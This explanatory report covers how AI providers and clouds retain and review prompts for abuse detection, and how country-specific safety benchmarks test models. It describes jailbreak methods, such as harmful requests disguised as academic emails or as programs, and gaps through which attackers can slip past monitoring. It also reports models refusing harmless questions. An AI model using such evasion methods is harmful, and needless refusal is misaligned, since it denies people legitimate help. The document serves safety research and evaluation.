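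A provider can keep some information about a request without keeping the text. Under its own zero-retention agreements, Anthropic stores the results of its safety classifiers, so it could notice an account that triggered them 50 times in a week. But those results only cover what the classifier was built to detect at the time. If researchers discover a new jailbreak, a provider with a month of stored text can search it for earlier uses, which it couldn't do with classifier results alone.

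Businesses have good reasons to accept this weakness. Law firms hold privileged documents and drug companies hold safety reports, and rules limit who may see them. In the hypothetical case, bank customers paste suspicious messages into the operator's chatbot, often with their names and account details, and a cloud provider that never stored those messages cannot leak them.

### Amazon Bedrock from April to June 2026

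In April 2026, AWS described Bedrock's abuse detection as fully automated. Classifiers checked inputs and outputs, and AWS used the scores to look for recurring behaviour. AWS did not store the text or let anyone read it. It might give developers anonymised classifier scores, but not the text.

AWS changed its general terms on 1 June. According to ConductAtlas, the new version allowed abuse detection systems to store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days.

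Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock eight days later, with the further condition that customers switch on a setting called provider_data_share, which let AWS keep their prompts and answers and share them with Anthropic. Anthropic required 30 days of retention and human review. AWS warned in its launch post that once customers opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". The condition did not apply to older Claude models.

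Anthropic gave a different account of where the data went, telling Bedrock customers that they would have to enable retention but that the retained data "stays in your AWS environment". Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at the consultancy Securosis, suggested that both accounts could be true if AWS stored the text and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. Neither company had confirmed this. In August, AWS was still promising on its Bedrock security page that the service never shares customers' data with model providers.

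It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic ever received text from Bedrock customers. The period in question is fairly short, because the US government's order took Fable 5 offline from 12 June until the start of July, and AWS had replaced the sharing requirement by early September.

### Objections to the June terms

Farris complained mainly that Bedrock was no longer neutral. Companies had chosen it because it stood between them and the developers, and many had told their own clients that no developer would see their data. He argued that with Fable 5, Bedrock became Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

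The change also created legal work. In European data protection law, a processor handles personal data on another company's behalf, and a sub-processor is a company the processor brings in. Farris concluded that Anthropic had become a sub-processor, so customers would have to amend contracts, update their lists of sub-processors and reconsider the legal basis for each use. InfoQ quotes a German practitioner who called the requirement a "deal breaker". Another commenter handled health data, which US law allowed them to share only with companies that had signed a special agreement, and they had one with AWS but not with Anthropic.

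Farris also raised the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from US companies even when the companies store it abroad. He doubted that Anthropic would resist pressure from the US government to hand over customers' data.

Farris's last objection was to how AWS introduced the setting. Anyone with the right key could change it for an entire account with one command. AWS logged the change under a different name from other Bedrock events, so a company's existing alarms might miss it. AWS had a way to block the setting across an organisation but had not published it when the model launched. Farris accepted that customers are responsible for their own configuration, but their security teams first heard of the setting on launch day and had no chance to prepare.

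### Anthropic's replies

In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that retention would be unpopular and might hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still considered the policy "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

Anthropic's employees could access only conversations that its systems had flagged for potential serious harm or that a customer had asked in writing for it to examine. Only a small group of approved reviewers could open them, with tools that prevented copying and a log that the reviewers could not alter. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required otherwise. The company has repeatedly denied that it wanted the data for training.

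These controls address the fear that Anthropic's staff would browse client files. A company still needs the right contracts with a sub-processor, however careful the sub-processor is.

The objection about US law is weaker for companies that were already using Bedrock, because AWS is also an American company and was always subject to the CLOUD Act. But after retention began in June, a legal order could have obtained a month of prompts from Bedrock's abuse detection system, which before then would not have held even the previous week's.

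Anthropic has also not explained why it chose 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argues only for storing data for a "meaningful period". In the calculation above, 30 days is too short to catch an attacker who sends one request a week.

### Covered Models

The retention rule applies to Anthropic's Covered Models, which the company considers much more capable than earlier models and more dangerous if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were designated on 9 June 2026, their 5.1 versions on 31 August, and their 5.2 versions on 9 November.

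The policies "follow the model" to every cloud that offers it. If they covered only Anthropic's own platform, an attacker could buy access to the same model from a cloud provider that kept no records.

Anthropic has made a temporary exception that lets eligible business customers use the Fable models with zero data retention while it introduces a permanent alternative. The exception covers only a customer's "own internal business applications". The hypothetical operator might qualify for a tool that its engineers use, but its public chatbot would not qualify because it serves subscribers and the bank's customers.

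A company that builds products on Claude can offer zero retention to its own eligible business customers if it reaches an agreement with Anthropic. The operator could try to negotiate such an agreement for the bank. Without one, the bank would have to accept 30 days of retention or ask the operator to use an older model.

The exception affects only stored data. Anthropic's usage policy and the classifiers that check requests as they arrive still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception, including for misuse.

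### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced the permanent alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September 2026. More than 100 customers had helped develop it, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. They included telecom companies and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

EFS separates three jobs that Anthropic had combined in June, which were storing the text, searching it and reading what the search found.

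1. The customer keeps prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys and access rules.
2. An automated system searches a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.
3. When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers.
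4. The customer's security team collects the report, looks up the conversations in its own storage and decides what to do.

No employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

The arrangement deals with much of the June criticism. A bank's confidential text stays in storage it already uses, and its own trained staff read the alerts. But the customer must still keep a copy, which a thief could steal or a court could order the customer to produce. The arrangement therefore does not restore zero data retention in the ordinary sense, a point Popular AI (2026) made before the launch in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*. The encryption keys help less than they might because the automated system has to read the text to search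 it.

OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, two weeks earlier. Customers can keep the data on infrastructure they control or let OpenAI store it, encrypted with keys they control. According to Axios, the system looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined warning that excludes the prompts and answers. OpenAI calls this compatible with zero data retention, although the customer or OpenAI still stores the text for a time. The larger difference from EFS is that OpenAI receives the warning, so it would learn of a possible problem even if the customer did nothing. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September.

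### Amazon Bedrock by November

AWS dropped the requirement to share data with Anthropic when it launched Fable 5.1 at the start of September. HKU SPACE's copy of the announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, describes a new setting called aws_review. Under this setting, AWS keeps the prompts and answers and may have its own staff review them, and Anthropic receives neither. According to ConductAtlas, AWS also removed from its terms a reference to the data processing agreement for transfers to Anthropic on 2 September.

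In early November, AWS set out the new division in its documentation for the European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for European customers with strict data requirements. AWS keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days and searches it automatically. Its staff may review traffic that a classifier has flagged.

The global documentation matches this on the main points. A late November version of AWS's data retention page adds Fable 5.2 and lists provider_data_share as a "legacy" setting. Customers who turned that setting on in June don't need to change anything, because AWS now treats it like aws_review and does not support sharing with developers "today".

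Some details remain inconsistent. According to the European abuse detection page, human reviewers see only flagged traffic, but according to the global retention page, AWS may review "any request" to a Fable model. AWS keeps data for *up to* 30 days, while Anthropic's rule for Covered Models requires *at least* 30. Anthropic's service terms still give it the right to retain and review data about Covered Models, although AWS does not currently pass it any. A partner that has promised clients Anthropic will never see their data is relying on AWS's current practice.

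A partner can limit how much data AWS keeps. Retention depends on the model as well as the setting, so AWS does not store requests to Claude Opus 4.8 even in an account that uses aws_review. Bedrock rejects requests to the Fable models from accounts with zero retention switched on. The operator could therefore allow retention in one project for its fraud chatbot and forbid it everywhere else. It would also need to check where Bedrock processes its requests, because when Bedrock sends a request to another region, AWS stores the text there.

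Anthropic had deployed EFS to its first customers by 24 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). Kovacs (2026) describes this stage as a public beta in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. EFS works on Anthropic's own platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud, but not yet on Microsoft Foundry. On Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the automated search and the data never leaves the provider's environment.

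The temporary zero-retention exception on Bedrock ends on 31 December 2026. From January, AWS will keep the traffic of eligible customers for 30 days as well. Customers who want that traffic in their own storage will need a working EFS setup by then.

### When customers review their own alerts

A customer's staff can often judge an alert better than reviewers at Anthropic or AWS. They know that the person asking about network intrusions works on the security team, or that an employee whose login is active at 3 am left the company last month. In a regional deployment, they may also be the only reviewers who can read the users' language. Microsoft warns that abuse detection may be less accurate without human review, so it helps that EFS keeps people involved.

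But the customer may not want to find misuse. If an alert concerns a profitable client, the hypothetical operator would lose revenue by closing the account. An executive might be responsible for the misuse, or the whole company might be a front for fraud. When Anthropic or AWS reviewed alerts, at least one reviewer worked for a different company from the suspect. Anthropic does limit EFS to eligible organisations, which probably excludes most sham companies, and its real-time classifiers still run. It is unclear whether a customer must answer a Safety Case, or whether Anthropic or the cloud provider finds out if the customer ignores one.

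Someone also has to review the reports. Large banks have security teams that watch for alerts around the clock, whereas a small integrator might have one administrator who reads the reports on Monday morning. EFS can send its reports to the software that security teams already use, but that does not help a company without such a team.

Misuse that spans several customers is harder to detect when each customer reviews only its own alerts. If the attacker in the earlier calculation sends four requests through the operator's chatbot and three through a rival's, each company holds only part of the evidence, and neither part is enough to trigger an alarm. A developer or cloud provider with both sets of records could combine them. Anthropic designed EFS to connect activity across time and accounts, but did not explain in its announcement whether the system can connect the accounts of different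 customers, each with its own storage and keys.

The developer also learns less. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider uses the stored conversations to train models or classifiers. If the operator's staff find a jailbreak that works in the local language, Anthropic can fix the weakness for other countries only if the operator reports it.

Local fraud may not trigger an alert. Anthropic's examples of serious misuse are cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials. A series of requests to write messages impersonating a small country's bank might never produce a Safety Case, so the operator would still need its own monitoring for the frauds its subscribers face.

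### OpenAI's models on Bedrock

AWS treats OpenAI's proprietary models differently. According to the same European documentation, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and searches it automatically. The page does not provide for human review. Eligible customers can ask for zero retention, and AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models altogether.

This protects more of the customer's privacy, since AWS never stores most ordinary conversations. But it misses a series like the seven requests in the earlier calculation, because none of them looks suspicious enough to flag and so AWS would keep none of them. A more sensitive classifier would catch some of these requests, but AWS would also store more harmless text.

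An operator could therefore use Claude and an OpenAI model on Bedrock for the same chatbot, with a month of complete records for one model and almost none for the other. A fraudster who noticed this could use the model with almost no records.

### Microsoft's abuse monitoring

Microsoft monitors the OpenAI models it sells on Azure. According to Microsoft, its systems and staff analyse prompts and answers for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a customer is breaking Microsoft's rules. Customers who handle highly sensitive data, or who have no right to let Microsoft store it, can apply for modified monitoring without storage or human review if they meet extra conditions.

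Customers with modified monitoring still get notices of potential abuse and need to be ready to respond. Microsoft usually lets a customer explain or fix the problem, but may suspend or terminate access if the abuse is severe or continues. Microsoft's approach predates EFS and is simpler. A trusted customer can opt out of review, and Microsoft accepts that it may miss more misuse as a result. Under EFS, the customer keeps the records and takes over the review.

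Claude on Microsoft's cloud works differently from OpenAI's models there. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum that cites the company's documentation, Anthropic runs Claude on infrastructure it manages and is the data processor for prompts and answers. Microsoft handles identity and billing. A partner that moved its chatbot from Claude on Bedrock to Claude on Foundry would therefore keep the same model but send its users' conversations to Anthropic.

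The table compares the main arrangements as of late November 2026, before any special exemption.

| Model and service | Text kept for abuse detection | Who may review it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable models on Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS |
| Fable models on Bedrock with EFS | All traffic in the monitoring window, in the customer's storage | The customer |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | None | Nobody |
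| OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Automated systems |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Prompts and answers, unless Microsoft approves modified monitoring | Microsoft |
| Fable models on Microsoft Foundry | All traffic, at least 30 days | Anthropic |

### Sovereign and disconnected clouds

A sovereign cloud keeps data and operations under the control of a particular country or region, but the cloud provider may still have access to them. In the European Sovereign Cloud, AWS stores and searches Fable traffic, so a European ministry that uses a Fable model there has to trust AWS's staff with any conversation they review. The developer receives no text, as on the rest of Bedrock.

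A disconnected cloud has no link to outside networks, so neither the developer nor an outside cloud provider can watch for misuse of a model running on it or switch the model off remotely. Only the organisation that runs the system can keep records, and it may be the one most likely to misuse the model. Armies and intelligence services use disconnected clouds for secret work, and some companies use them for industrial processes. KT plans to let customers run its Mi:dm K 3.0 models offline.

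Anthropic's list of platforms for the Fable models includes no disconnected cloud, and it is unclear how the Covered Models rule would work in one. On Bedrock, the automated search already runs entirely inside AWS's environment, so it seems technically possible in principle for a disconnected site to run its own copy and send alerts to its own security team. Someone would have to bring in updates by hand as attackers found new methods. Anthropic would also need another way to check that the customer had left the monitor on, such as regular inspections by people with security clearance.

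## Who tests for harms specific to a country

Monitoring finds misuse once a product is in use. Testing can find weaknesses before release, but only if it covers the harms people in the product's market face. Many of these are local harms, which depend on a country's language, law, politics or common frauds.

South Korea's rental system makes possible a type of fraud specific to the country. Under a *jeonse* lease, the tenant pays the landlord a large deposit instead of monthly rent and gets it back when the lease ends. A dishonest landlord can hide earlier mortgages on the property. The lender then has first claim on the property's value, and the tenant may never get the deposit back. An English safety test might include a question about fake holiday lets, but even a perfect Korean translation of that question would not test whether a model helps a landlord forge a property record.

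### Why translation is not enough

Researchers often make safety tests for other languages by translating English ones. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) reviewed 43 studies and found that many relied on machine translation alone. Nearly 90% of the datasets included at least one of the languages with the most digital resources, while 7.7% included a language with almost none. Only 30% of the datasets were described as containing adversarial prompts.

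Translated tests are still useful. Instructions for making a bomb are dangerous everywhere, and a translated request for them can show whether a model that refuses in English also refuses in Korean. But a translated test won't cover a crime that the original test's writers had never heard of. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) adapted an English test to Korea and found that only 8–10% of its questions contained anything cultural to adapt.

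No company in the hypothetical operator's chain could write a full set of local tests alone. The developer knows how it trained the model and which jailbreaks have worked against it in other countries. The operator knows what its system prompt and filters do, and its staff can read complaints in the local language. The bank has its customers' fraud reports, including the exact wording of this month's fake messages. The cloud provider may have records of misuse by many customers, depending on the model. Police and regulators hear from victims at every bank.

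Developers and regional partners each have reasons to keep what they know about local harms to themselves. A developer that published a working jailbreak would help attackers, and a partner such as a bank may not want to disclose that its customers have lost money.

### How XL-SafetyBench was made

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) brought some of this knowledge together. Its 17 authors include employees of the Korean firm AIM Intelligence, Korea's AI Safety Institute, KT, BMW and Microsoft, whose AI red team took part. The benchmark has 5,500 test cases for ten countries, each paired with one language: the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India (Hindi), Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates (Arabic).

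For each country, 450 of the cases are jailbreaks. The researchers made them in three steps.

1. A language model with web search proposed harms specific to the country, and a second model checked them. Two native speakers rated the candidates, and the researchers kept the best five in each of five categories, such as crime and political misinformation. They added five harms per category that were the same in every country, such as voice phishing, which made 50 harms in all.
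2. Language models wrote requests in the local language that stated the harmful aim openly. The native speakers' rankings decided which three to keep for each harm.
3. Another model disguised each request and kept trying new versions until it had one successful attack against each of three target models.

For *jeonse* fraud, the open request was for a way to forge the property register to hide earlier loans. One disguised version was an email in which a supposed professor gave an ethics approval number and requested historical examples of digital property crime for a research dataset.

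The other 100 cases for each country test whether a model notices a cultural problem that the user has overlooked. In one Turkish scenario, the user mentions throwing away bread as a minor detail of a larger task. Many people in Turkey consider this disrespectful. The user isn't attacking the model, and a refusal wouldn't help. A good answer helps with the task and points out that throwing away the bread may seem disrespectful.

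The 20 native speakers had each lived in their country for at least 15 years. Half were authors and half were freelancers. The two speakers for each country worked independently, and either could veto a case as unnatural or irrelevant.

### Results for ten frontier models

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer. Choi and colleagues counted partial or indirect help as harmful too. In the table, a lower attack success rate is better, as is a higher share of cultural problems noticed.

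| Model | Attack success, US | Attack success, South Korea | Attack success, UAE | Attack success, ten-country average | Cultural problems noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4% | 4.9% | 9.1% | 2.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0% | 7.1% | 21.1% | 5.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.1% | 29.1% | 40.4% | 18.1% | 60.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 38.9% | 26.2% | 30.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 61.8% | 78.4% | 43.4% | 76.1% |
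| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 45.3% | 63.8% | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.1% | 74.2% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.3% | 69.3% | 84.7% | 59.2% | 42.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 92.0% | 11.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 13.8% |

A partner that read only the American results would badly misjudge some of these models. Grok 4.20 gave harmful answers to 3.1% of the American attacks but 38.9% of the Korean ones. Averaged over the ten models, the rate was 34.5% for the United States, 52.8% for South Korea and 57.0% for the UAE. Each country was tested in only one language, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from the language and how much from the country's particular harms.

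The country-specific harms were barely harder for the models to refuse than the shared ones (45.3% against 44.2%). The shared requests also mentioned local banks and messaging apps, which may have narrowed the difference. The main benefit of including *jeonse* fraud is therefore that developers can see how their models handle a crime the test would otherwise miss.

The benchmark includes only attacks that had already worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-nano, or on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This could put those companies' newer models at a disadvantage in comparisons with Anthropic's. GPT-5.2 graded the answers and agreed with human graders 82.9% of the time on a sample of 700 jailbreak responses. All the models predate Claude Fable 5.

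When asked directly about each cultural sensitivity, the models recognised the problem 83.2% of the time on average, but they noticed it 49.9% of the time when it was a detail in a longer request. Grok 4.20 fell from 83.9% to 25.4%. A test made up only of direct questions about Turkish customs would have rated it about as highly as GPT-5.4, which noticed far more in the longer requests.

### Local models that look safe because they fail to answer

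Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries, three for each country except the United States. Several had low attack success rates because they did not produce usable answers. The researchers call this "comprehension-masked safety".

They sorted answers to the jailbreaks into harmful answers, proper refusals, and irrelevant or incoherent replies. The three shares add up to 100%, so a larger share of nonsense leaves a smaller share for the other two. The last column of the table leaves out the nonsense and shows harmful answers as a share of harmful answers and proper refusals combined.

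| Model | Country | Harmful | Proper refusal | Irrelevant or incoherent | Harmful, as a share of usable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0% | 29.1% | 62.9% | 22% |
| Kumru-2B | Türkiye | 17.6% | 37.7% | 44.7% | 32% |
| Teuken-7B | Germany | 17.6% | 28.0% | 54.4% | 39% |
| Param2-17B | India | 24.2% | 3.1% | 72.7% | 89% |
| SOLAR-100B | South Korea | 32.0% | 34.9% | 33.1% | 48% |
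| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7% | 63.7% | 1.6% | 35% |
| EXAONE-236B | South Korea | 45.6% | 50.8% | 3.6% | 47% |

Param2-17B properly refused only 3.1% of the attacks, and nearly nine in ten of its usable replies were harmful. Yet its attack success rate is lower than Sarvam-105B's, so someone choosing an Indian model by that rate alone would pick it. The two Korean models have almost the same rate when nonsensical replies are excluded, but SOLAR-100B appears much safer when they are counted.

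Across the 27 models, the correlation between harmful and nonsensical answers was −0.81, partly because one answer can't count as both. There is other evidence that some models did not understand the prompts. CroissantLLM and Kumru-2B scored close to chance on a general knowledge test, and the researchers excluded 96 French prompts that were too long for CroissantLLM to process.

This kind of safety could disappear after an upgrade. If the hypothetical operator replaced a weak local model with one that understood the language better, the new model might give a fraudster a useful answer where the old one had given only a confusing one.

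Local models did poorly on the cultural scenarios as well. The best, EXAONE-236B, detected 30% of the problems, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4 in the Korean scenarios. Training on a country's language evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will apply the country's customs.

### KT's assessment of its own model

KT tested Mi:dm 2.0 and the LG and Meta models with about 30,000 jailbreak prompts, which started as plain harmful requests in ten risk categories. About 5,000 of the prompts were longer conversations. Graders scored the answers from 0 to 7 against criteria written for each request. The table gives KT's attack success rates by risk area.

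| Model | Violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm | Politics, religion and specialist advice | Privacy, crime, copyright and weapons | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mi:dm 2.0 (KT) | 30.8% | 46.9% | 40.8% | 36.7% |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B (LG) | 35.5% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 36.4% | 45.2% | 45.7% | 41.8% |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B (LG) | 43.7% | 59.9% | 52.5% | 49.2% |

Mi:dm did worst on politics, religion and specialist advice, also the subjects where local knowledge matters most. Meta's model did slightly better on them. KT's explanation is that judgements on these subjects depend on culture and social values, whereas most people agree about violence.

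Mi:dm refused 21.3% of harmless prompts that touched on violence, sex, hate or self-harm and 9.1% of those about legal matters, but none about politics, religion or specialist advice. A model that scores well on safety could therefore refuse to tell a Korean teenager how to help a friend who self-harms.

Mi:dm came first overall in KT's own harmful-prompt and jailbreak tests, but not in either of the public Korean tests that KT also ran. On KoBBQ, a social bias benchmark, it scored 81.4% against 90.0% for the larger EXAONE model. On the LLM Trustworthiness Benchmark, it scored 83.6% against 87.5%. KT objected that the second benchmark marks neutral answers as wrong, and calculated that 97.6% of Mi:dm's answers were acceptable if neutral ones counted. The objection is reasonable, but KT gave the recalculated figure only for its own model. The public tests used multiple-choice questions and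 measured different things, so they don't show that KT's tests were unfair, but the difference in results is a reason why a bank buying from KT might want tests run by somebody else.

None of these figures covers SOTA K, the version of GPT-4o that KT adapted with Microsoft. KT says its red-teaming targets all the large language models it has, which would include SOTA K, but its published results cover only Mi:dm and the LG and Meta models. In its ESG report, KT (2025) lists a custom model based on GPT among its plans for business customers. XL-SafetyBench doesn't include SOTA K either, even though KT and Microsoft both contributed to the benchmark. There appears to be no public safety test of SOTA K.

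### Two Korean tests that disagree

KT also developed KSAFE-MM with Korea University and released it on 16 June 2026. It tests models that accept images as well as text, and its subjects include rental fraud and Dokdo, islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute*. The researchers drew its local topics from a list of 98 social issues and from Korean online communities. In one failure they describe, a model falsely linked North Korea to the May 18 Democratic Uprising.

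Kim and colleagues found that local detail made attacks more effective. Against Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, attacks that were only translated into Korean succeeded 37.4% of the time, while versions adapted to Korea succeeded 40.1% of the time. Jailbreaking made a far larger difference. Gemma 27B gave harmful answers to 13.4% of harmful questions about Korean topics when they were asked directly, but to 74.2% when they were disguised as a program to run.

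The 12 models in KSAFE-MM also differed greatly in how often they refused. Naver's HyperCLOVA X THINK had the lowest attack success rate on Korean topics, 10.4%, and refused 51.0% of the prompts. SK Telecom's A.X 4.0 VL Light refused 2.0% and gave harmful answers to 43.0%. Models that refused these harmful prompts often also tended to refuse harmless questions in a separate test. One model refused a request to translate public statements about Dokdo and explain why they were controversial, which a journalist might easily ask for.

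Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, found that writing prompts in Korean usually made attacks less effective. Their test, from the US company Scale AI and Korea's AI Safety Institute, has 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive military information. They wrote four versions of 670 tasks: English and Korean prompts about the United States, and English and Korean prompts about Korea. Translators replaced Groom Lake, for example, with Korea's Anheung test site. This let the researchers measure the effect of language separately from that of setting.

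Each task has up to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer contains specific harmful details, each weighted from 1 to 3 by severity. The score is the weight of the details present divided by the total weight, times 100. A safe refusal scores zero. If three questions have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and the answer contains only the most severe detail, it scores 50.

Switching from English to Korean lowered the score by an average of about 10 points across 14 models, and switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. Some of this was general caution, since models also refused more harmless requests in Korean, in some cases up to twice as many. But for 12 of the 14 models, the answers that were not refusals also contained less harmful detail in Korean.

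Lee and colleagues suspect that translation weakened the attacks. Red-teamers had refined the prompts against American models, and a trick that depends on wording or pace may not work in another language. To check, the researchers removed the tricks and asked for the harmful content directly. The average difference between the languages almost vanished, but results varied by type of model. The closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, while the five open models from outside Korea complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points.

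This helps reconcile the two tests. KSAFE-MM used new questions about Korean subjects, added images and tested mostly open models. The XL-SafetyBench results fit the same explanation, because its attacks were developed in Korean from the start and Korea had one of the highest attack success rates. The tests differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation. Still, a partner that translates English jailbreaks and sees few failures has learned little about what a Korean-speaking attacker could do.

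### Kazakh, Russian and a mixture of the two

Many people in Kazakhstan speak both Kazakh and Russian and switch between them within a sentence. *Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with questions in both languages. It adapted a Chinese safety test and added questions about Kazakhstan and Russia.

Questions specific to the two countries made up about 38% of the Russian set but produced 85% of GPT-4o's unsafe answers (464 of 544). The share was also 85% for Llama 3.1 70B. The models did particularly badly on disputed historical events and politically sensitive topics. A Russian-language test without these country-specific questions would have missed most of the unsafe answers.

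Most models appeared safer in Kazakh than in Russian. GPT-4o, for example, gave safe answers to 95.8% of the Kazakh questions and 87.6% of the Russian ones. The Russian set had extra questions about Russia, which accounts for some of the difference. Goloburda and colleagues also suspect that models often failed to understand the Kazakh questions and replied with harmless generalities, much as some local models did in XL-SafetyBench.

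Mixing the languages changed the results again. The researchers asked four models the same 500 questions in Kazakh, in Russian and in a mixture of the two. Llama 3.1 70B gave 50 unsafe answers in Kazakh, 34 in Russian and 86 in the mixture. GPT-4o gave 8, 27 and 19. An operator in Kazakhstan would know that its customers mix the two languages, but a developer that tested each language separately might not think to combine them.

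Comparing safety figures from different tests can easily mislead a buyer. For a newer Kazakh test, *KZ-SafetyPrompts*, Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) wrote 5,717 prompts directly in Kazakh, many in the style of a child or teenager, and GPT-4o refused only 28.2% of them. This doesn't contradict the 95.8% safe answers reported by Goloburda and colleagues, because the prompts and the scoring were different. Zaghouani and colleagues counted refusals, while Goloburda and colleagues counted any harmless reply as safe, including general information.

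### Tests organised by public bodies

Governments have started to organise tests across companies and borders. Korea's science ministry hosted a red-teaming event at the COEX centre in Seoul on 11 and 12 April 2024, according to Smart City Korea's *Gen AI Korea 2024 Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. Later that year, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the US non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a regional challenge with participants from nine Asian countries. The participants looked for cultural bias in four models (SEA-LION, Claude, Aya and Llama), in English and in their own languages. The organisers wanted people who knew their country's stereotypes, which doesn't require skill at jailbreaking.

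In 2025 national AI safety institutes and similar bodies ran a joint test in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Singapore led it, and participants included Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and crime, and compared automatic grading with human grading. Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automatic graders varied between languages. Because the prompts were translations, the test could show whether the models still refused harmful requests in Telugu or Kiswahili, but not how they handled frauds found only in Kenya or southern India.

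A shared test can also be built around local harms. *AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a Korean test set of 11,480 items covering 35 risks in text, images, video and audio. University experts wrote the first 10%, trained crowdworkers working for a data company produced the rest, and three people labelled each item. Kakao, a large Korean internet company, then tried the test on commercial models and reported problems to the designers.

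The table shows who ran the main tests and, where it is known, who paid.

| Test | Who ran it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| XL-SafetyBench | AIM Intelligence with KT, Microsoft, BMW, Korea's AI Safety Institute and others | Unclear; the project paid ten freelancers, and ten authors did the same work without extra pay |
| KT's assessment of Mi:dm | KT | Presumably KT |
| KSAFE-MM | Korea University and KT | Half from a joint KT and Korea University centre, half from Korean public grants |
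| ROK-FORTRESS | Scale AI and Korea's AI Safety Institute | The internal fund of ETRI, a Korean state research institute |
| *Qorǵau* | Mainly Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI in Abu Dhabi | Unclear |
| Singapore challenge | IMDA and Humane Intelligence | Presumably IMDA |
| Joint ten-language test | National AI safety institutes, led by Singapore | Presumably the participating governments |

Korean has had so much testing partly because Korean companies and public bodies paid for it. Both Kazakh tests came from universities in the Gulf. A country without a large operator or a well-funded institute may have to wait for someone abroad to develop a test.

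### Who should do the testing

One answer is that the developer should test in every language it sells its model in. The developer can retrain the model, and one fix then reaches every partner. Claude Sonnet 4.5's attack success rate stayed below 10% in all ten XL-SafetyBench countries, so a developer can evidently make a model resist attacks in many languages. A company selling frontier models can also easily afford local expertise, since Choi and colleagues used only two native speakers per country.

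But the developer's tests don't cover the system prompt, filters and perhaps fine-tuning that the partner adds before users get the model. XL-SafetyBench has the same limitation, since the only standing instruction it gave the models was to reply in the local language. A developer would also struggle to keep up with the fake messages circulating in 100 countries. "Every language it sells in" is also harder to apply than it sounds, because a company that sells its model in Kazakhstan could test Russian, declare the country covered and ignore Kazakh.

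Another answer is that each partner should test for its own market. The partner has the finished product, knows how customers write, and can repeat the tests whenever it changes the system prompt. But it also wants to launch the product. KT put considerable effort into its testing and published some unflattering numbers, but it still chose the questions, the criteria and the competitors. Even the GSMA tool KT used to rate its responsible-AI work is meant only for internal use. A small integrator may have nobody who can write a jailbreak. If five operators serve one country, they may all write the same test without seeing each other's failures.

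A public body could write one test for all five and report the results the same way for each. It could also ask police and banks about recent frauds that no single company has seen. Part of such a test has to stay secret, or developers could train their models on the answers. Scale AI and its partners published 791 of the ROK-FORTRESS tasks and held back the other 444.

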